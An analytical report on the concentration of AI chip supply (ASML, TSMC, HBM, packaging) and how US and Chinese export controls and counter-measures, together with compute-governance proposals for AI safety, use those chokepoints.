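xLight, an American start-up with government backing, is developing a particle accelerator to supply EUV light to ASML's scanners, so its success would not displace ASML. Canon sells a machine that presses the pattern into the wafer like a stamp, but it has sold few, and no foundry makes leading logic chips with it. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, is in theory the most direct threat to ASML. It prints with X-rays and plans to run its own fabs from about 2028, which would bypass TSMC as well. It had raised about $100 million by late 2025. ASML says EUV took it 17 years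 and more than €6 billion, so Substrate would have to develop its technology much faster to meet its schedule.

### Do custom chips strengthen TSMC or its rivals?

Each new custom accelerator designer that goes to TSMC reinforces this concentration by adding to the volume that pays for its next factory and gives its engineers more practice. But large designers also have the money and motive to bring on a second supplier.

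Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated that across seven generations of memory chips, a producer's unit cost fell by about 20 per cent each time its accumulated output doubled. Firms learned only a third as much from a rival's output as from their own. If TSMC has made nine units for every one that its rival has made, the rival's effective experience is 1 + 9/3 = 4, and TSMC's is 9 + 1/3 = 9.3. TSMC is then 1.2 doublings ahead, which leaves the rival's costs about 31 per cent higher.

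If custom chips double the total and TSMC gets all the new orders, the rival's disadvantage grows to 37 per cent. If a fifth of the new orders go to the rival, it shrinks to 27 per cent. Memory chips of the 1970s and 1980s are a rough guide to a modern foundry. The change is small either way, so the new volume does not lock in TSMC's lead, and losing a few orders would not erase it. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation carried over only weakly to the next, which gives Intel some hope for its 14A process.

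Shortages probably influence designers more than cost does. Suppose a company needs a million accelerators a year and loses $25,500 for each one it doesn't get, which is the gain per chip in the shortage case worked out earlier. If TSMC leaves it 5 per cent short, it loses about $1.3 billion. Sending a fifth of its packaging to a rival that charges 40 per cent more and ruins more chips would cost about $184 million a year, which is worthwhile if such a shortage has at least a 14 per cent chance of happening. A second version of the logic design for another foundry might cost up to $500 million, which would require a 39 per cent chance. A $20 billion fab would have to prevent about sixteen such shortages to cover its cost.

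Designers have mostly behaved as this arithmetic predicts. Google and Microsoft are trying a second packager. Among the large buyers, only Tesla has paid for a second version of an accelerator's logic, and only Tesla and SpaceX talk about building a factory. Governments are paying for much of the remaining effort to diversify supply, for reasons that go beyond the price of chips.

Large customers have in the past both displaced a dominant supplier and strengthened one. Apple used to depend on Samsung, a rival phone maker, for its iPhone processors. It moved most of its orders to TSMC in 2014, split them between the two in 2015, and returned to a single supplier, TSMC, in 2016. The second source Apple had sponsored became the new dominant firm. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23 per cent of ASML, already the front-runner, and gave it €1.38 billion for research, largely to speed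 up EUV. Nikon, ASML's main rival, never brought an EUV machine to market.

The evidence so far suggests that logic, memory and lithography will stay concentrated, at least until about 2030. TSMC raised its monthly CoWoS capacity by about 70 per cent in 2025, while no large cloud company's accelerator has yet reached volume production on Intel's process or in its packages. The second-source effect is likely to appear first in packaging, and Google's ninth-generation TPU will be its earliest large test.

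## Would the governments that hold the remaining levers use them?

If logic chips, memory and lithography stay concentrated until about 2030, a handful of governments will still be able to decide who gets advanced accelerators, whoever designs them, but they might not use that power. A government can trade its control away in a negotiation, or hold back because the other side could withhold something in return. Its laws may also let it cut off foreigners but not domestic companies. The United States has used chip chokepoints more than any other country, so most of the evidence comes from its record.

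### Cutting off and looking in

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) developed a theory of how states use such positions, which they call weaponised interdependence. Companies tend to build the networks that carry money, goods and data around a few hubs. A new bank joins the payment system that other banks already use, and a busy supplier learns faster than a new one. Companies build hubs for efficiency or profit, but a government with authority over a hub can use it against other states.

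Such a government can keep others from using the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. To do either, it needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions able to use that control.

Their two case studies differ in the second requirement. SWIFT is the messaging service that banks use for international payments. The United States and its European allies could read its traffic and cut off a country's banks, as long as they agreed. On the internet, American agencies collected vast amounts of data from companies under American jurisdiction, but the United States had no institutions that could make those companies cut others off from the network.

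Because Nvidia is an American company, Washington could both refuse export licences for its chips and ask for its sales records. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. When a cloud company makes chips for itself, the government has no outside seller to ask for such records.

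### From one government to several

As buyers move to custom accelerators, control shifts from Nvidia to the suppliers that all chip designers share, and most of those suppliers are primarily under the jurisdiction of governments other than the United States.

| Step | Government with direct authority | How the United States reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's and Broadcom's designs | United States | Directly |
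| Advanced logic chips | Taiwan, and South Korea for Samsung | Foreign direct product rule |
| HBM | South Korea for nearly 80 per cent, United States for Micron | Foreign direct product rule, and directly |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Agreement with the Dutch government |
| Other chipmaking tools | Mainly United States and Japan | Directly, and by agreement with Japan |

Farrell and Newman expect states to need each other's help when control of the hubs is spread among them. In chipmaking, how much help they need depends on whether suppliers compete. An accelerator needs every step in the table, and only a Dutch company makes EUV machines, so the Netherlands could deny a country new ones without anyone's agreement. A Korean ban on HBM sales would leave Micron free to sell, just as American limits on Lam Research's etching machines left Tokyo Electron free to sell to China. Washington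 therefore needs cooperation only from governments whose companies could replace a banned supplier.

The United States has authority over TSMC and Samsung because they need American machines and software, and custom accelerators don't reduce that need. It is less certain that allies will keep tolerating this authority. Farrell and Newman, citing the political scientist Daniel Drezner, think American power over networks could erode quickly if allies decided that Washington was abusing it, because allies control other hubs or could build alternatives.

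Allies have some grounds for complaint. Besi, the Dutch maker of bonding machines, relies on China for much of its sales, so a ban would cost it far more than an American cloud company. According to ABC News, a Senate proposal would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Compulsion would close the gap that allows Tokyo Electron's sales, but also give allied companies a reason to design American parts out of their products. So far allied companies have complied. TSMC and Samsung paused some Chinese orders as soon as the November 2026 rule took effect.

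### American policy since January 2025

| Date | Change | Effect on access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| November 2025 | Washington suspends its Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
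| January 2026 | Washington considers H200 sales to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts remote access and sales to five more countries | Tighter |

The Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers and licensed chip exports accordingly. Morrison Foerster says the government abandoned it because of protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The government did not formally withdraw the rule for another year and a half, which left companies unsure which provisions still applied. The Affiliates Rule would have extended American blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

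The H200 decision shows how much depends on China. Trump agreed to the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, and the Commerce Department eased its licensing policy the following January. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, which allowed Washington to collect a 25 per cent tariff. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists ten approved Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) gives the allowance as up to 100,000 chips each. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the licences could have supplied up to a million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all Chinese designers are likely to produce in 2026.

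Most of those chips never arrived. Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. Beijing then began approving imports case by case, and James reports that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval by early November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

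On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had stopped shipping them. If an H200 sells for about $27,000, that is roughly 90,000 chips. Most of the stock in Hong Kong must therefore have been sold in other quarters or still be unsold, unless the reported number is too high.

Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government was willing to do without them to protect domestic designers. A threat to withhold finished accelerators is weak against a government that already restricts their import. China has been much more willing to import HBM and chipmaking machines, which its companies have stockpiled, smuggled or bought wherever the rules allowed. The United States therefore probably has more leverage over China through the shared suppliers than through Nvidia, and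 the spread of custom accelerators leaves that leverage largely intact.

### Who wants the controls, and who doesn't

Nvidia enforces American controls but has also been one of their main opponents. The January relaxation followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then its chief executive. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market. The $2.4 billion from H200s was only about 6 per cent of what Nvidia earned from AI computing hardware in an average quarter of 2025, but Huang was arguing about a market that could grow much larger. The government also had a financial interest. If the tariff applied to the full price, it collected about $600 million from that quarter's sales.

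Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Bonifacic's *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (2026) says that Nvidia's trade compliance staff will now report to a new committee. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Kress did not say why the H200 shipments had stopped or whether they would resume. It is too early to tell whether Nvidia has changed its mind about controls or is keeping quiet during a scandal.

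Officials also disagree with one another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. When BIS (2026) issued the November rule, it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. An agency doesn't usually say that others wrote its rules. The episode suggests that the use of a chokepoint can depend on which department has the most influence with the president at the time.

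Custom accelerators will change which companies lobby over export controls. Google and Amazon keep most of their chips, so a ban on selling accelerators to China costs them little. The November rule also exempts American-owned data centres from the new licences in South-East Asia and Brazil. Limits on renting out compute affect them more. As they sell more chips to outsiders, they will come to share Nvidia's interest in open export markets. A government might soon face opposition to its controls from several powerful companies, when opposition from one was already awkward.

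### China's counter-levers

Farrell and Newman predicted that states targeted through chokepoints would look for hubs of their own to use against stronger rivals. China has found such hubs in minerals. It banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. It began restricting some rare earths in April 2025 and widened the controls dramatically that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Chipmaking machines use rare-earth magnets, so a long cut-off could affect TSMC's suppliers.

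Washington and Beijing have since suspended some of their measures. Digitimes' *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that Washington extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that Beijing suspended its October rare-earth controls, and others on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, until the same date. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports that Beijing renewed other suspensions at the same time, including that of export controls on 16 American organisations.

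*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of gaining "a bargaining advantage," which fits the Affiliates Rule well. A government that holds a control to bargain with will give it up for a large enough concession, and Beijing's concessions included rare earths.

China did not immediately retaliate against the November rule, though. On 24 November, eight days after Washington released it, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The previous suspension lasted a year and the new one lasts two months, so Beijing can soon reconsider. A separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of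 dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The leaders' meeting on 19 November produced no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

The threat of retaliation has limited American controls without ending them. Washington gave up a broad rule covering thousands of Chinese subsidiaries, at least for now, but added a narrower one on data centres during the truce. Allies have less room to act, because a Dutch or Korean government that used its lever at Washington's request could face Chinese retaliation with less to bargain with.

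### Should governments keep the supply chain narrow?

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with extreme risks from AI, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should use their remaining levers. If they decided that AI development had become too dangerous to continue, he writes, they would need to ban training runs above a set size, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, restrict research, and set up inspections that each country could trust. To enforce this, they would have to know where new chips go, which is much easier when few factories make them.

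Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold. But he thinks losing the ability to track new chips would be difficult to reverse, because fabs and machines are hard to take back once they have spread. He also finds no clear point where the loss becomes final, so he advises governments to act early.

Barnett also wants fewer direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and more remote access through large cloud companies. Custom accelerators help with this because a TPU that stays in Google's data centre is easier to find than a GPU in a bank's server room, but Google's decision to sell TPUs to banks works against it.

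Better algorithms may end governments' leverage over compute sooner than new factories do. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the low estimate, a developer could train its equivalent in the same time on about 400 chips after five years, roughly how long a new foundry takes to build. At the high estimate, 28 chips would be enough after two years. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research, though those limits would be harder to enforce than a rule on factories. A narrow supply chain gives governments an unknown number of years to act.

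Governments that use a chokepoint encourage others to find a way around it. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. After Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Farrell and Newman saw the same reaction among Chinese officials, who reconsidered their reliance on foreign chips, although Beijing already wanted its own chip industry. On-off use of the chokepoint since 2025 may be worse than either steady pressure or none, because it keeps giving China a reason to build its own supply chain and lets its companies stock up between restrictions.

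Concentration also creates risks unrelated to China. The experts consulted for *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) recommended redundant suppliers, enforcement against cartels and back-up plans in case trade between countries breaks down, with customers who depend on a few distant companies in mind. An earthquake in Taiwan could halt chip deliveries to hospitals as well as to AI developers.

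The two goals conflict less than they appear to. Barnett's minimum condition concerns which countries get chipmaking machines, and he accepts their spread to countries likely to join a future inspection scheme. TSMC's fabs in Arizona, Samsung's in Texas and Rapidus in Japan would all meet that condition if their host governments were willing to cooperate. All of them would make supply more resilient, and Samsung and Rapidus would also make it more competitive. Inspectors would have only a few more buildings to check. The conflict over China is sharper because the controls that keep machines out also make it harder to agree on inspections. Barnett recommends both controls and diplomacy with Beijing, and does not resolve that tension.

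### Using a chokepoint for safety

The United States has so far used its chip controls to compete with other states. Morrison Foerster describes their long-term aim as denying Chinese companies the compute to develop and use leading AI models for military and civilian purposes. The controls may reduce some dangers from AI by leaving fewer countries able to build the largest systems, but they do not limit what American companies may train.

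The closest thing to a safety measure was President Biden's October 2023 order, which required reports to the government but gave it no power to stop a training run. The order lasted fifteen months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide register of chip production, records of each chip's movements and tracking of critical manufacturing tools, partly to make a pause in AI development enforceable. No government has adopted the proposal.

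The export controls that Sastry and colleagues offered as evidence that governing AI through compute is possible are good evidence that governments can withhold chips from a foreign rival. But withholding chips for safety would mean restricting companies such as Google and OpenAI, which have lobbyists, voters and investors in the same country. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that denying compute to the domestic economy is senseless. It also warns that on-chip checks on how people use AI would create a security hole, or even a back door for surveillance, in every leading chip. This security objection applies to the most intrusive designs, and much less to counting chips as they leave a factory.

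The legal tools are missing too, because export law barely applies to chips that stay in the United States. In Farrell and Newman's account of the internet, American agencies used their access to gather information for years without gaining the power to cut anyone off. A safety policy built on chokepoints would probably also begin by gathering information, for example by requiring TSMC to include Google's and Nvidia's orders in the quarterly reports it already files.
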